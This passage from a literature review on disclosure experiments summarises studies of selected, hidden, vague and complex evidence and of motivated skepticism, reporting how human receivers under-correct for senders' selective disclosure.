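| One slot, 50 balls | 17.0 | 25.8 | 0.66 |
| Three slots, 10 balls | 24.7 | 30.9 | 0.80 |
| Three slots, 50 balls | 28.2 | 43.1 | 0.65 |

These shares are close to the 0.60 to 0.72 that receivers applied to silence in the number game without feedback. The two measures differ slightly because the adjustment here starts from the face value of the evidence instead of the prior mean. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, read both experiments as evidence that people correct for selection, but too little.

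Some of the shortfall may be unrelated to selection, because receivers also responded too weakly to the letters themselves. With one slot, their guesses rose by 15 points for each step up in grade, when 19 would have been right. People who find the task confusing, or who dislike extreme answers, will tend to stay too close to 0.50 whatever they see. But this tendency can't explain why receivers guessed 0.64 after an A picked from 50 balls, since the correct guess was close to 0.50 and they went too far from it.

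### Hidden and selected evidence compared

The next table shows how many percentage points receivers' guesses were above the best guess given how senders actually behaved. A message with every slot filled is unselected evidence if the sender had no spare balls, and selected evidence if the sender had 10 or 50.

| | All messages | Every slot filled | Nothing shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One slot, 1 ball | 6.63 | 4.95 | 9.89 |
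| Three slots, 3 balls | 5.24 | −3.34 | 14.64 |
| One slot, 10 balls | 11.73 | 11.64 | too few |
| One slot, 50 balls | 10.04 | 10.14 | too few |
| Three slots, 10 balls | 5.25 | 4.68 | too few |
| Three slots, 50 balls | 12.09 | 11.33 | too few |

Receivers were 10 to 15 points too optimistic when senders showed nothing and 5 to 12 points too optimistic about selected letters. They did better with unselected letters, where their errors of −3.34 and 4.68 points were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

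The result for silence with one slot and one ball can be roughly compared with the number game. The correct guess on an empty message would have been 0.18 if senders had hidden only Ds, and 0.30 if they had hidden every C and D. Receivers guessed about 0.10 too high, so they lowered their guesses in response to silence by 50% to 70% as much as they should have.

Farina and colleagues conclude that selection does more total harm than concealment, because receivers misjudge both by similar amounts but see selected evidence far more often. With one slot and one ball, the sender showed nothing in 168 of 495 messages. With 10 or 50 balls, nearly every message contained selected evidence.

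The averages support this conclusion in three of the four versions with a large pool. In the fourth, with three slots and 10 balls, the average error is the same as with 3 balls. Selection looks worse there only when the researchers compare messages of the same grade, which yields a difference of about 6 points. The estimate of 14.64 for silence rests on only 39 messages, because most senders with three slots who hid something still showed one or two letters. Selection was common in this experiment partly because four of the six versions gave senders plenty of balls to choose from. In a market, the balance between selection and silence depends on how much evidence sellers have and how much room they have to show it.

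Farina and colleagues suggest that both errors arise because some receivers are naive and take whatever they see at face value. Naive receivers would guess 0.82 after an A picked from 50 balls, and skeptical ones about 0.55, so an average of 0.64 would mean that about a third of receivers were naive. But the average would be the same if every receiver made two thirds of the adjustment from 0.82 to 0.55. Naivety about selection also doesn't easily explain why receivers' guesses were 5 points too high when the sender had only one letter to show.

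The average errors also understate how much information receivers lost. With three slots and 50 balls, an ideal receiver's guesses would have had a correlation of 0.39 with the urn's true color, but actual guesses had a correlation of only 0.15. Guessing 12 points too high every time would not have lowered the correlation, so guesses must also have varied a lot for reasons unrelated to the urn's color.

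As in the number game, a modest error cost little. Under the payment rule, guessing 10 points too high lowered the chance of winning by one percentage point, worth less than a cent. A receiver who took an A from 50 balls at face value lost about 7 cents.

### Why feedback did not cure the error

After every round, receivers saw the color of the urn, all the letters the sender had drawn, the message, their own guess and both payoffs. Jin and colleagues found that this kind of feedback had almost eliminated the error in the number game by the last 15 rounds. In the urn experiment, receivers were still too optimistic in the last 15 rounds in every version, although the evidence is weaker for the version with three slots and 10 balls.

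A likely reason is that noisy evidence makes mistakes hard to notice. A receiver who guesses 3 and then sees that the number was 1 knows how much too high the guess was, but one who guesses a 0.64 chance of red learns only whether the urn was red or yellow, and both happen often. If the correct guess is 0.55, the urn will be red 55 percent of the time, so in most rounds a receiver who guesses too high does better than one who guesses correctly.

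A receiver keeping count would need to see about 120 As to detect such an error. At that point the gap between 0.64 and 0.55 would reach twice the standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance. Receivers in the urn experiment played only 30 rounds. In the number game, about 15 blanks would be enough to detect an error of half a unit.

Receivers could also learn from the list of all the sender's letters, which they saw each round. A yellow urn produces five As in 50 draws on average, so they could see that an A was easy to find. They may have noticed this without being able to turn it into a probability. Farina and colleagues report that in many versions receivers grew more skeptical during the session, and a longer experiment might have reduced the error further.

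### When a person, a computer or chance picks the evidence

Researchers can also test for selection neglect by showing people the same evidence and changing only how the sender picks it. Farina and colleagues mention two earlier experiments that compared strategic with random selection, one by Brown and Fragiadakis (*Benign vs. Self-Serving Information Reduction*, a 2019 working paper) and one by Degan and colleagues.

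In the experiment by Degan and colleagues, a project consisted of two bins of 50 balls each. Each bin was equally likely to hold all red balls or all blue balls, and each red ball was worth one point. The sender chose one bin, and the computer revealed its color to both players. The receiver then approved the project and earned its value or refused it and kept a sure payment of 10, 40 or 70 points. The sender earned 100 points if the receiver approved and nothing otherwise.

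In the first 30 rounds, senders chose a bin blindly. In the next 30, they first learned the color of one bin. A sender who wants approval should choose that bin if it is red and the other one if it is blue. Human senders did this 84 percent of the time. Some receivers instead faced a computer that always followed this rule.

If the sender always follows this rule, a red bin is weaker evidence than before, because the sender may have chosen it after seeing that the other was blue. A blue bin means that both are blue. A fully rational receiver should change their decision in two cases:

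| | Average value, blind choice | Average value, informed choice | Sure payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red bin | 75 | 66.7 | 70 |
| Blue bin | 25 | 0 | 10 |

In both cases, the receiver should approve after a blind choice and refuse after an informed one. The threshold for switching also happens to be the same in both. A receiver who cares only about the average payoff will refuse only after making at least 60 percent of the warranted adjustment. For example, the receiver's estimate of the project's value after a red bin has to fall by 5 of the warranted 8.3 points before it drops to 70.

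The next table shows how often receivers approved in these two cases.

| | Human sender, blind | Human sender, informed | Computer, blind | Computer, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bin, sure payment of 70 | 51% | 46% | 65% | 46% |
| Blue bin, sure payment of 10 | 60% | 43% | 88% | 37% |

Receivers made their clearest errors when the computer sender revealed a blue bin, which meant the project was certainly worthless. They still approved it 37 percent of the time, giving up 10 points each time, worth one Canadian dollar if that round counted for payment. But receivers saw this case only two or three times on average, so they had little chance to learn from it.

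When the sender was human, approving after seeing a blue bin was not clearly a mistake. Human senders broke the rule 16 percent of the time, sometimes showing a blue bin when they knew the other one was red or might be. By Degan and colleagues' formula, a blue bin from the average human sender implies a project worth about 12 points, slightly more than the sure payment of 10.

Approval fell significantly in both cases when the sender was a computer, and in neither when the sender was human. But once senders were informed, approval rates were about the same for human and computer senders. The fall was larger with the computer because those receivers had approved more often in the blind rounds, when it made no difference who chose the bin, so it doesn't show that people see through a computer more easily. Each group had only 18 receivers, and the blind rounds always came first.

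In the journal version, *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence* (2023), Degan, Li and Xie also conclude that receivers do not adequately allow for the sender's manipulation.

Their leniency helped senders. If receivers had been fully rational, informed senders would never have won approval when the sure payment was 70, because even a red bin would not have been good enough, and senders would have done better choosing blindly. Instead, the chance of approval rose from 29 to 34 percent when senders could pick.

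Selection sometimes helped receivers. With a sure payment of 40, they should approve whenever at least one bin is red. A sender who knows one bin's color is better at finding a red one, so the evidence leads receivers to approve in more of the cases where they should. Their expected payoff rose from 54 to 57 points. With a sure payment of 70, they should approve only if both bins are red, and their payoff fell from 70 to 68. In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020) studied a different game, in which senders made two claims and only one could be checked. Receivers earned about the same whether they or the senders chose which claim to check.

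### More evidence, or evidence from both sides

A rule that makes senders fill every slot does little to limit selection. In the urn experiment, senders with 10 or 50 balls already filled nearly all their slots. Even with one slot and one ball, where senders often hid their letter, Farina and colleagues estimate only a small benefit from compulsory disclosure. In their simulation, the correlation between guesses and the true color stayed at 0.32 if receivers interpreted each letter as before, and rose to 0.34 if their guesses became correct on average. The gain is small partly because the rule also stops honest senders from withholding a good letter when the urn is yellow, and receivers can learn from that silence.

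More slots helped only when the pool was small. With 10 balls, going from one slot to three raised the correlation from 0.26 to 0.62. With 50 balls, the correlation fell from 0.23 to 0.15, a difference that is not statistically significant. A sender with 50 balls can usually find three As even in a yellow urn.

Another possibility is to let two senders with opposite interests select from their own evidence. In Cao and Sun's theoretical model, this could work even if receivers ignore selection and simply average what they see. In a version of their example, each side has 100 findings, of which 20 have the value 9 and 80 have the value 4, so the true average is 5. The side that wants a high estimate shows its 20 nines, and the side that wants a low one shows its 80 fours. Receivers see 100 findings in total, and these also average 5.

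This works only if each side loses the space it leaves empty. If both sides could fill their full share with findings they like, the nines and the fours would count equally, and the receiver would estimate 6.5.

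## Vague, complicated and partial disclosure

Sellers with bad news have options besides stating it plainly or saying nothing. A college that ranks tenth can call itself a top-ten college. A credit card company that has to disclose a fee can put it in the fine print, and a company that did well in one city and badly in another can report only the good results. These statements are all true and tell buyers more than silence would, but buyers should still ask why the seller chose to present the facts that way.

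### Why "2 to 5" means 2

In *Spin Doctors*, Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) ran two versions of the number game, one of which let senders be vague. Their 158 participants played 15 rounds in Munich, in fixed roles, and learned the secret number and the guess after every round. The number was equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 5. In the flexible version, senders could report any range that contained their number, or say nothing. A sender with a 2 could report "2", "1 to 3" or "2 to 5", but not "3 to 5". In the precise version, senders could report only the exact number or say nothing.

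Suppose a receiver sees "2 to 5". A sender with a 5 could have reported "5" and received the highest possible guess. A sender with a 4 could have reported "4 to 5", which nobody would take to mean less than 4, and one with a 3 could have reported "3 to 5". Only a sender with a 2 had no better range to report, so "2 to 5" means 2. Grossman uses the same reasoning to argue that a box of apples labeled "at least six" holds exactly six.

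A naive receiver doesn't ask what else the sender could have reported and guesses the middle of the range.

| Secret number | Sender's best message | Skeptical guess | Naive guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Silence | 0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | "1 to 5" | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | "2 to 5" | 2 | 3.5 |
| 3 | "3 to 5" | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | "4 to 5" | 4 | 4.5 |
| 5 | "5" | 5 | 5 |

More senders can exploit naive receivers with ranges than with silence. Silence helps only senders with below-average numbers, but a range helps even a sender whose number is 4. One naive receiver in a large crowd is enough to give senders a reason to be vague. Skeptical receivers lose nothing, because each number leads to a different message and they can work out the exact number from it.

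Most senders worked this out. From the first rounds, senders with a 3 most often reported "3 to 5", and those with a 4 most often reported "4 to 5". Senders with a 2 mostly stayed silent in the first five rounds and then switched to "2 to 5". Senders with a 1 stayed silent more often than they reported "1 to 5".

### How receivers read the ranges

To compare messages of different widths, Deversi and colleagues rescaled every guess so that 0 is the bottom of the message's range and 1 is the top. They treated silence as the range "0 to 5". A naive guess is always at 0.5. The last row below is calculated from their averages.

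| | Flexible version: ranges and silence | Precise version: silence |
|---|---|---|
| Average position of the guess | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Average position of the true number | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Share of the warranted discount | 0.68 | 0.68 |

If these averages held for the message "2 to 5", the true number behind it would average about 2.4 and receivers would guess about 2.75. A naive receiver would guess 3.5. Relative to what senders' behavior justified, receivers were as skeptical in the flexible version as they were about silence in the precise version. But the flexible figure combines ranges with silence, so receivers may have read the ranges alone somewhat better or worse. Both shares are a little below the 0.73 that receivers in Jin and colleagues' number game reached in their first 15 rounds with feedback.

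Receivers improved with practice. The average position of their guesses fell from 0.32 in the first five rounds to 0.19 in the last five in the flexible version, and from 0.38 to 0.27 in the precise one. They still guessed significantly too high in the last five rounds, but 15 rounds is a short time to learn. In the number game, the error took more than 30 rounds to disappear.

The experiment also suggests that some receivers were skeptical while others ignored the sender's motives entirely, rather than that everyone adjusted by two thirds. The guesses formed two clusters. In the flexible version, one cluster was at the bottom of the range and the other exactly in the middle. In the precise version, one was near the correct guess and the other again in the middle. The two groups were not sharply separate, though. Deversi and colleagues classed 43 percent of receivers as naive, but a receiver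 needed to guess the exact middle in only 15 percent of the relevant rounds to be classed that way.

Deversi and colleagues mention a similar game by Li and Schipper (2020) in which senders could report any set of numbers that included the true one. Participants played both roles during the experiment, and their choices suggested that senders and receivers reasoned several steps ahead.

### Would a ban on vagueness help?

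A regulator could allow silence but require anyone who discloses to be exact. Stiftung Warentest, Germany's main tester of consumer products, similarly bars companies from advertising a summary grade such as "very good" without the precise mark.

Requiring precise numbers leads some senders who would have reported a range to stay silent. In the experiment, senders disclosed something 75 percent of the time when they could report a range and 52 percent when they had to be precise. Skeptical receivers do worse under the rule, because they could have inferred the exact number from a range but now have to guess which low number a silent sender has. The rule helps naive receivers, though, because senders with higher numbers can no longer mislead them.

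Suppose a third of receivers are naive. With ranges, the naive receivers miss by 1.25 on average and the skeptical ones never miss, so the overall average error is 0.42. Under the precise rule, suppose senders with a 0 or a 1 stay silent. The naive receivers then miss by 0.67 on average and the skeptical ones by 0.17, so the overall average falls to 0.33. Deversi and colleagues prove that the precise rule lowers the average error whatever the share of naive receivers.

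Their data support this only in part. Naive receivers' guesses were 0.25 closer to the truth in the precise version, a significant difference. Skeptical receivers' guesses were 0.14 further away, which could be chance. Across all receivers, guesses improved by only 0.06, which was not significant. The improvement rose to 0.16 and became significant when the researchers kept only the 70 percent of rounds in which senders had behaved as the theory predicts, a restriction they chose after seeing the results. They justify it by saying that a few senders in the precise version hid a 5, which caused very large errors, and that professional marketers would seldom do this.

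### Showing one card of two

A sender can also be vague by showing only part of the evidence. In *Communication with Evidence in the Lab* (Hagenbach and Perez-Richet, 2018), the sender saw two colored cards and could show both, one or neither. The receiver earned money only by choosing the action that matched the sender's actual cards.

The researchers varied what senders wanted. In some games, certain senders had nothing to gain from being mistaken for anyone else, and they nearly always showed both cards. Senders who would have gained from being mistaken for someone else usually showed one card or none. A receiver who sees only one card should therefore ask which senders would benefit from hiding the other.

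This question has no clear answer when senders' wishes form a cycle. Hagenbach and Perez-Richet give the example of a phone company that may enter the tablet market. If it has decided to enter, it wants its rival to think it will stay out, and so not prepare. If it has decided to stay out, it wants the rival to waste money preparing. The company could therefore have a reason to stay silent in either case. Receivers did worse in games of this kind, and the senders who wanted to mislead them tended to do better. Part of the difference comes from the games themselves, because even a perfect reasoner can infer less in them.

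Receivers almost never made guesses that contradicted a card they had seen. More than 96 percent of their choices were also consistent with a procedure in which each side repeatedly rules out moves that make no sense given what the other side might do. That figure overstates how skeptical receivers were, because in many rounds they had no opportunity to fail. When Hagenbach and Perez-Richet counted only choices where failure was possible, the failure rate reached 33 percent at the hardest step of reasoning.

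These results can't be converted into a share of the warranted discount, because the receiver was either right or wrong about the cards and many of the games had no scale from bad to good.

All the receivers in these experiments knew what the sender could have shown. Hagenbach and Perez-Richet cite an earlier experiment by King and Wallin (1991) in which sellers could report subsets of the possible values. Buyers were not skeptical enough when sellers had additional ways to disclose that the buyers didn't know about. Someone who doesn't know that a wine could carry the name of a famous region learns little from a label that mentions only the country.

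### Numbers that are hard to add up

In *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018), senders had to disclose a secret number from 1 to 10, but they could make it hard to work out. The sender chose how many numbers the report would contain, from 1 to 20, and the computer generated that many whole numbers between −10 and 10 that added up to the secret number. For example, a report of four numbers for a secret number of 3 might be 7, −9, 2 and 3. The receiver had 60 seconds to guess the secret number, without paper or a calculator. If time ran out, the computer entered a random guess.

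The 294 participants in the main sessions switched roles at random and saw the secret number after each of the 30 rounds. If receivers can't reliably add up the numbers in a long report, the unraveling argument applies to length, and everyone except senders with a 1 should write short reports. Instead, senders with a 1 or a 2 used at least 15 numbers 72 percent of the time, while senders with a 9 or a 10 used five or fewer about three quarters of the time.

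When a report had at least 15 numbers and the receiver answered in time, the secret number averaged 3.72 and the guess 4.10. The discount formula, with a prior mean of 5.5, gives a share of 0.79. This share isn't comparable with the shares for silence, because a receiver who added the numbers correctly would score 1 even without thinking about the sender's motives.

### Bad arithmetic or a failure to ask why

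Arithmetic mistakes will raise the average guess even if receivers understand exactly what senders are doing. In most long reports, the sender is hiding a low number, and nobody can guess below 1, so any wrong guess about a 1 is too high.

A skeptical receiver can partly correct for this. Suppose the numbers seem to add up to 7. Long reports seldom add up to 7, so a receiver who isn't sure of the sum should suspect a mistake and guess lower. Receivers may not do this because they don't realize that long reports usually have low totals, or because they are too confident in their addition.

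To tell these apart, Jin and colleagues gave 160 of the participants a paid test of four sums, each of 20 numbers, with no sender involved. When then asked how many they had got right, a third overestimated their score. The researchers had also asked all participants for the average secret number behind reports of 16 to 20 numbers. Only 13 percent answered too high. The average answer was 2.5, well below the true average of 3.6, so most people were if anything too suspicious of long reports when asked about them in general. Yet their guesses during the game had averaged 4.2.

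The researchers then simulated receivers with different weaknesses and compared them with the real ones. The table shows how far guesses on long reports exceeded the secret number. The last column averages the others, weighted by how often senders with each number sent a long report.

| | Numbers 1–3 | Numbers 4–7 | Numbers 8–10 | All long reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual receivers | 0.77 | 0.10 | −0.89 | 0.38 |
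| Simulated: arithmetic errors and some random guesses | 0.71 | −0.18 | −1.66 | 0.18 |
| The same, with 13% naive about length | 0.73 | −0.15 | −1.55 | 0.21 |
| The same, with overconfidence instead | 0.75 | 0.02 | −0.90 | 0.34 |

Arithmetic errors and random guesses account for roughly half of the average error. Overconfidence explains most of the rest, and naivety about length adds little. This breakdown assumes that only 13 percent of receivers were naive, a figure that comes from unpaid answers people gave after playing 30 rounds. Some may have known that senders use long reports to hide low numbers but not thought of it while adding. Such receivers would guess much as overconfident ones do, since both take their sum at face value.

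A further test removed the sender. The researchers told seventy participants how often each answer would occur, using the frequencies from the game, and then had them add up another set of long reports. When the answer was 1, participants guessed 0.95 too high on average, compared with 1.33 in the game. When it was 2, they guessed 0.82 too high, compared with 1.27. These differences were not statistically significant, but the test was small and could have missed a real one. At least a large part of the error seems to arise even when there is no sender with a motive to hide the answer.

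In the first version of the paper, Jin and colleagues concluded that receivers correctly understood what complexity implied and were merely overconfident. The 2022 journal version, also called *Complex Disclosure*, lists both naivety and overconfidence as possible causes. Among participants who took the addition test, those who were more naive or more overconfident guessed higher.

Feedback helped receivers less with long reports than it had with silence. The average miss on long reports fell only from 1.27 in the first ten rounds to 1.00 in the last ten, and it was about the same in separate sessions without feedback. A receiver who guesses too high about a blank can learn to guess lower next time, but one who adds wrongly may think it was just a careless mistake. Even a receiver who learns the right lesson about long reports still has to add 20 numbers in a minute.

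### Hiding one of two attributes

A company that sells in Boston and New York might tell investors only about its New York sales. Farina and Leccese (2025) use this example in *Hiding a Flaw?* to ask whether silence is more conspicuous when the sender has just disclosed something else. Investors can see that the company was able to report one city's sales and chose not to report Boston's.

The researchers recruited 120 students at the University of Maryland. Half played a game with one secret number from 1 to 5, much like the original number game. The other half played with two such numbers, drawn independently. Senders could show both numbers, one or neither, and receivers guessed each number separately. Everyone kept the same role for 50 rounds and got no feedback.

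By the unraveling argument, a sender who shows one number and hides the other must be hiding a 1.

Senders disclosed more when they had two numbers. They showed 51 percent of their 2s, compared with 29 percent in the one-number game, and 16 percent of their 1s, compared with 6 percent. Disclosure of 3s, 4s and 5s hardly changed. In 37 percent of rounds, senders showed one number and hid the other, and the hidden number was almost always no higher than the one they showed.

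In the last 20 rounds, the researchers paid people to state their beliefs accurately. Receivers were less suspicious than in the one-number game, although senders thought that hiding one number while showing the other would make receivers more suspicious.

| | One number, hidden | Two numbers, both hidden | Two numbers, one hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess that senders expected | 1.98 | 1.97 | 1.75 |
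| Actual average guess | 2.25 | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Average hidden number | 1.79 | 1.91 | 1.83 |
| Share of the warranted discount | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

The shares are calculated from the published averages. With one number, the share is close to the 0.60 that Jin and colleagues' receivers reached without feedback. With two numbers, receivers applied only about a third of the warranted discount when the sender showed one and hid the other. Because the two games were otherwise nearly the same, this is the clearest case here of receivers doing worse with partial disclosure than with plain silence.

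Farina and Leccese conclude that receivers treat the sender's two disclosure decisions as unrelated. Receivers' stated beliefs fit this, since they expected about the same hidden number whether or not the sender had shown the other one. They also thought it quite possible that the hidden number was higher than the visible one, although senders seldom hid the higher number and showed the lower one.

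But if receivers had simply treated the decisions as unrelated, they would have been as skeptical as in the one-number game, and they were less skeptical than that. Perhaps making two guesses left them less attention for each. Chance may also have played a part, since each game had only 30 receivers. The difference in guesses is statistically significant, but not by much.

With a second attribute, disclosure rose from 57 to 65 percent, but receivers did not become harder to fool. Senders expected receivers to be more suspicious than they were, and Farina and Leccese estimate that senders disclosed more low numbers than was profitable. Without feedback, senders could not discover this. A company that can watch how investors react may soon learn that it can leave out an unfavorable figure.

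## When the skeptical conclusion is unwelcome

In the experiments so far, receivers cared about the secret number only because a good guess earned them money. Outside the laboratory, people often hope for a particular answer. A shopper may want to believe a product is ethically made, and a student may want to believe they are likely to succeed. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet (2025) tested whether people read vague messages less skeptically when the skeptical conclusion would be unwelcome. In their preregistered plan (Hagenbach and Saucet, 2021), they asked whether people might be "cognitively able but psychologically reluctant" to draw that conclusion.

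### A game about one's own intelligence

The 464 participants, mostly students in Berlin, first had 15 minutes to solve 15 picture puzzles from a standard intelligence test. Half then became senders and half receivers. They played ten rounds with changing partners and got no feedback.

In each round, the sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5, which the receiver had to guess. For some receivers, the number was their own rank on the test in a group of five, where 1 was the best. The computer drew the other four members again each round from 99 people who had taken the test earlier. For the remaining receivers, the number was a meaningless rank, because the computer gave each of them a random score and compared it with four other random scores.

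Senders didn't know what the number stood for, and receivers knew that they didn't. This kept senders from softening bad news out of kindness.

Senders could report any range of numbers that included the true one. For example, a sender with a 3 could report "3", "1 to 3" or "1 to 5". Receivers earned 5 euros minus 1 euro for each rank their guess was off, but only one of the ten rounds counted for payment, so a miss of one rank cost 10 cents on average.

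Some senders earned more when the receiver guessed a high number, and others when the receiver guessed a low one. A skeptical receiver would therefore take the message "1 to 5" to mean 1 if the sender wants a high guess and 5 if the sender wants a low one. When the number is the receiver's own rank on the test, the skeptical conclusion is first place in one case and last place in the other.

Most senders behaved as these readings assume. Those who wanted a high guess reported "at least" their number 68 percent of the time, and those who wanted a low guess reported "at most" their number 71 percent of the time.

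### Less skepticism when it hurts

Hagenbach and Saucet scored each guess by its position in the range the sender had reported, from 0 at the least skeptical end to 1 at the most skeptical. Because the benchmark is the worst case, the score can't be compared with the shares of the warranted discount in earlier sections, but it can be used to compare groups that saw similar messages.

The averages below come from the regression estimates in the 2022 version of the paper. They cover 1,605 guesses by 200 receivers, about 50 in each group. The researchers had dropped 16 receivers because of computer failures and another 16 who usually guessed outside the reported range. Including the latter 16 did not change the main results.

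| | Meaningless rank | Own rank on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Sender wants a high guess, so skepticism points to the best rank in the range | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Sender wants a low guess, so skepticism points to the worst rank in the range | 0.58 | 0.47 |

Receivers for whom the skeptical conclusion was painful scored 0.11 lower than those who made the same inference about a meaningless rank, a statistically significant difference. After the message "1 to 5", this means their guesses were almost half a rank more flattering. Put another way, about one guess in ten moved from the skeptical half of the range to the other half.

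Receivers from the same pool, facing senders with the same incentives, came closer to the skeptical conclusion when the rank was meaningless, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why people failed to draw it when it was painful. The receivers in the top right of the table were also guessing their rank on the test, and they were at least as skeptical as anyone else, which rules out the possibility that thinking about one's own intelligence is distracting in itself. But each person played only one version, so the experiment shows what such people can do on average, not that any particular receiver held back.

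When the skeptical conclusion was flattering, skepticism was 0.05 higher than with a meaningless rank, which could easily be chance. Hagenbach and Saucet suggest that these receivers had already reached the limit of their reasoning. That is possible, although an average of 0.64 is well below 1. The estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of 0.05 to a rise of 0.15, so a flattering conclusion may increase skepticism by as much as an unwelcome one reduces it.

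Even when the skeptical conclusion was painful, receivers guessed within the range the sender had reported more than 99 percent of the time. This fits Kunda's view in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people tend to reach the conclusions they want but can do so only within limits.

### Wishful thinking or honest confidence

Receivers might also have resisted a low rank because they honestly thought they had done well. Senders didn't always choose their most favorable message, so "1 to 5" didn't always mean 5. Someone with good reason to expect a high rank would be right to guess somewhat better than 5. A receiver with a meaningless rank has no such reason. Confidence would make receivers less skeptical when the skeptical conclusion is painful and more skeptical when it is flattering, which is the pattern in the table.

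Receivers were fairly confident before the game, thinking they were more likely to be in the second or third fifth of test takers than in the fourth or last. In an earlier draft, Hagenbach and Saucet reported that more confident receivers were less skeptical when skepticism was painful and more skeptical when it was flattering.

To address this, they repeated the comparison without the most confident receivers. The rest were still significantly less skeptical when skepticism was painful. Honest confidence is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but these receivers may still have been mildly optimistic about themselves, and we can't tell from the experiment how much that contributed.

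Hagenbach and Saucet later added two treatments. Their registry entry lists 340 games with a meaningless rank and "modified priors", and 300 games with fixed pay for the intelligence test. The first treatment presumably gave receivers of a meaningless rank a reason to expect a good or bad one. In the earlier games, participants had earned half a euro per solved puzzle, so a low rank also meant less money. Fixed pay would remove that complication too. The published article still concludes that people are less skeptical when skepticism threatens their self-image.

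Differences in ability don't explain the result. People who solved more puzzles were generally more skeptical, with an average score of 0.62 in the upper half and 0.54 in the lower half. But the receivers who faced painful conclusions had solved an average of one more puzzle than those in the matching neutral group.

### Distorting a belief or stopping early

Hagenbach and Saucet offer two models of how people avoid the painful conclusion. In one, the receiver works out what the message means and then adopts a more comfortable belief. In the other, the receiver reasons step by step, and the number of steps they take depends on the conclusion those steps lead to.

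The 2022 version contains a formula for distorted beliefs. Rewritten for ranks, where a lower number is better, it has a receiver who has inferred rank *s* choose to believe in the rank *e* that maximizes

−(*e* − *s*)² − α*e*.

The first term is the penalty for being wrong, and α (alpha) measures how much the receiver cares about their self-image. The best choice is *e* = *s* − α/2, or the best rank in the reported range if the formula gives a better rank than that. With an α of 1, a receiver who infers that they came fifth chooses 4.5.

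If a sender who wants a low guess reports "3 to 5", the receiver should rule out 3 and then 4, leaving 5. Each step eliminates the most pleasant rank remaining, so a receiver can sense that the conclusion will be unwelcome and stop before reaching *s*.

The two explanations can predict different errors. The table compares a receiver who shifts their belief by half a rank with one who rules out one number and guesses the middle of the remaining numbers.

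| Message from a sender who wants a low guess | Skeptical guess | Belief distorted by half a rank | Reasoning stopped after one number |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4 to 5" | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| "3 to 5" | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| "1 to 5" | 5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

In these simple versions, distortion produces the same error however long the range is, while early stopping produces the largest errors when the range is long. People find long ranges harder even with no personal stake, so a useful test would check whether the gap in error between the neutral and painful versions grows with length.

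Hagenbach and Saucet counted how many steps each guess would have required. When the sender wanted a low guess, 54 percent of receivers with a meaningless rank made at least one guess that required ruling out three or more numbers, compared with 19 percent of receivers whose number was their own rank. For four numbers, the shares were 24 and 4 percent. This suggests that receivers stopped reasoning earlier when the number was their own rank, but it doesn't prove it, because the researchers inferred the steps from the guesses. Someone who concluded that they came fifth but guessed 4 would look like someone who stopped thinking. Receivers with a meaningless rank also got slightly longer messages on average, which gave them more chances to show many steps.

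Response times would be more informative. People who stop reasoning early should answer painful messages faster than neutral ones, while people who distort their beliefs should not, because they still do all the reasoning. Researchers could also tell receivers the average true number behind each message. People who had stopped early would no longer need to work it out, but someone determined to believe in a better rank could still think they were an exception.

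Hagenbach and Saucet suggest that receivers may use senders' occasional mistakes as an excuse. A receiver who sees "1 to 5" can tell themselves that this sender probably had a 2 and chose badly. Replacing the sender with a computer that receivers know always follows the best strategy would remove that excuse. If receivers then became as skeptical about painful conclusions as they are about neutral ones, distortion would be the better explanation, because the chain of reasoning is just as long with a predictable sender.

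An older experiment on brands counts somewhat against early stopping. *Motivated Reasoning* (2000) reports that people process messages more systematically when the messages conflict with a brand preference the researchers had induced. But those messages were openly unwelcome, whereas receivers in the disclosure game discover that "1 to 5" is bad news only by thinking about the sender.

### Do other stakes have the same effect?

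Hagenbach and Saucet argue from their result that compulsory disclosure matters more when the truth is hard to face. Their example is consumers who would rather not infer from a missing green label that a product harms the environment. The same argument could apply to a reviewer who hopes a project will succeed and receives a report that omits some results. Nobody appears to have run the disclosure game with stakes of either kind, so these extensions are conjecture.

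The closest comparable experiment found no effect even for self-image. *The ego is no fool* (Burro and Castagnetti, 2024) studied 317 receivers at a university in Lima, who guessed a rank from 1 to 10 that came either from an intelligence test or from a random draw. The sender named a single rank and was free to lie. If self-image weakens skepticism, receivers should have been easier to fool about their own intelligence when senders profited from flattery. They guessed an average rank of 4.64 when it came from the test and 4.30 when it was random, so they were, if anything, less willing to believe they had done well on the test. The beliefs they stated after the game showed no significant effect either.

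Burro and Castagnetti ran their experiment in 2020, before the one in Berlin, so it was not designed as a replication. They point out that their senders could lie and could not report a range, and that their participants played only once. Receivers may also have had little reasoning to avoid, because it is obvious why a sender who profits from flattery would name a high rank. This is a guess, but it would fit early stopping better than distortion.

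The Lima experiment could also have missed a real effect. Its pooled comparison had an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of 0.71 ranks, but the Berlin effect would be only a little over half a rank on a ten-rank scale. However, Burro and Castagnetti handled confidence more carefully. They varied the odds of the random ranks, and receivers in the neutral groups ended up with prior beliefs similar to those of receivers who had taken the test for their rank.

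Evidence from politics suggests that senders expect people to believe what they like to hear. In *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, Thaler (2021) matched senders with receivers whose party's position the facts either supported or contradicted. Senders he rewarded for being rated truthful told the truth less often, because they adapted their messages to the receiver's party. Receivers did not rate these senders any lower. But the senders could send false messages, so the experiment did not test how people read silence. Thaler also warns that in such a game it is hard to separate wishful thinking from reasoning about the other player.

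More generally, it is still unclear when people reason toward the answer they want and what mental process this involves. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) lists both among the open questions.

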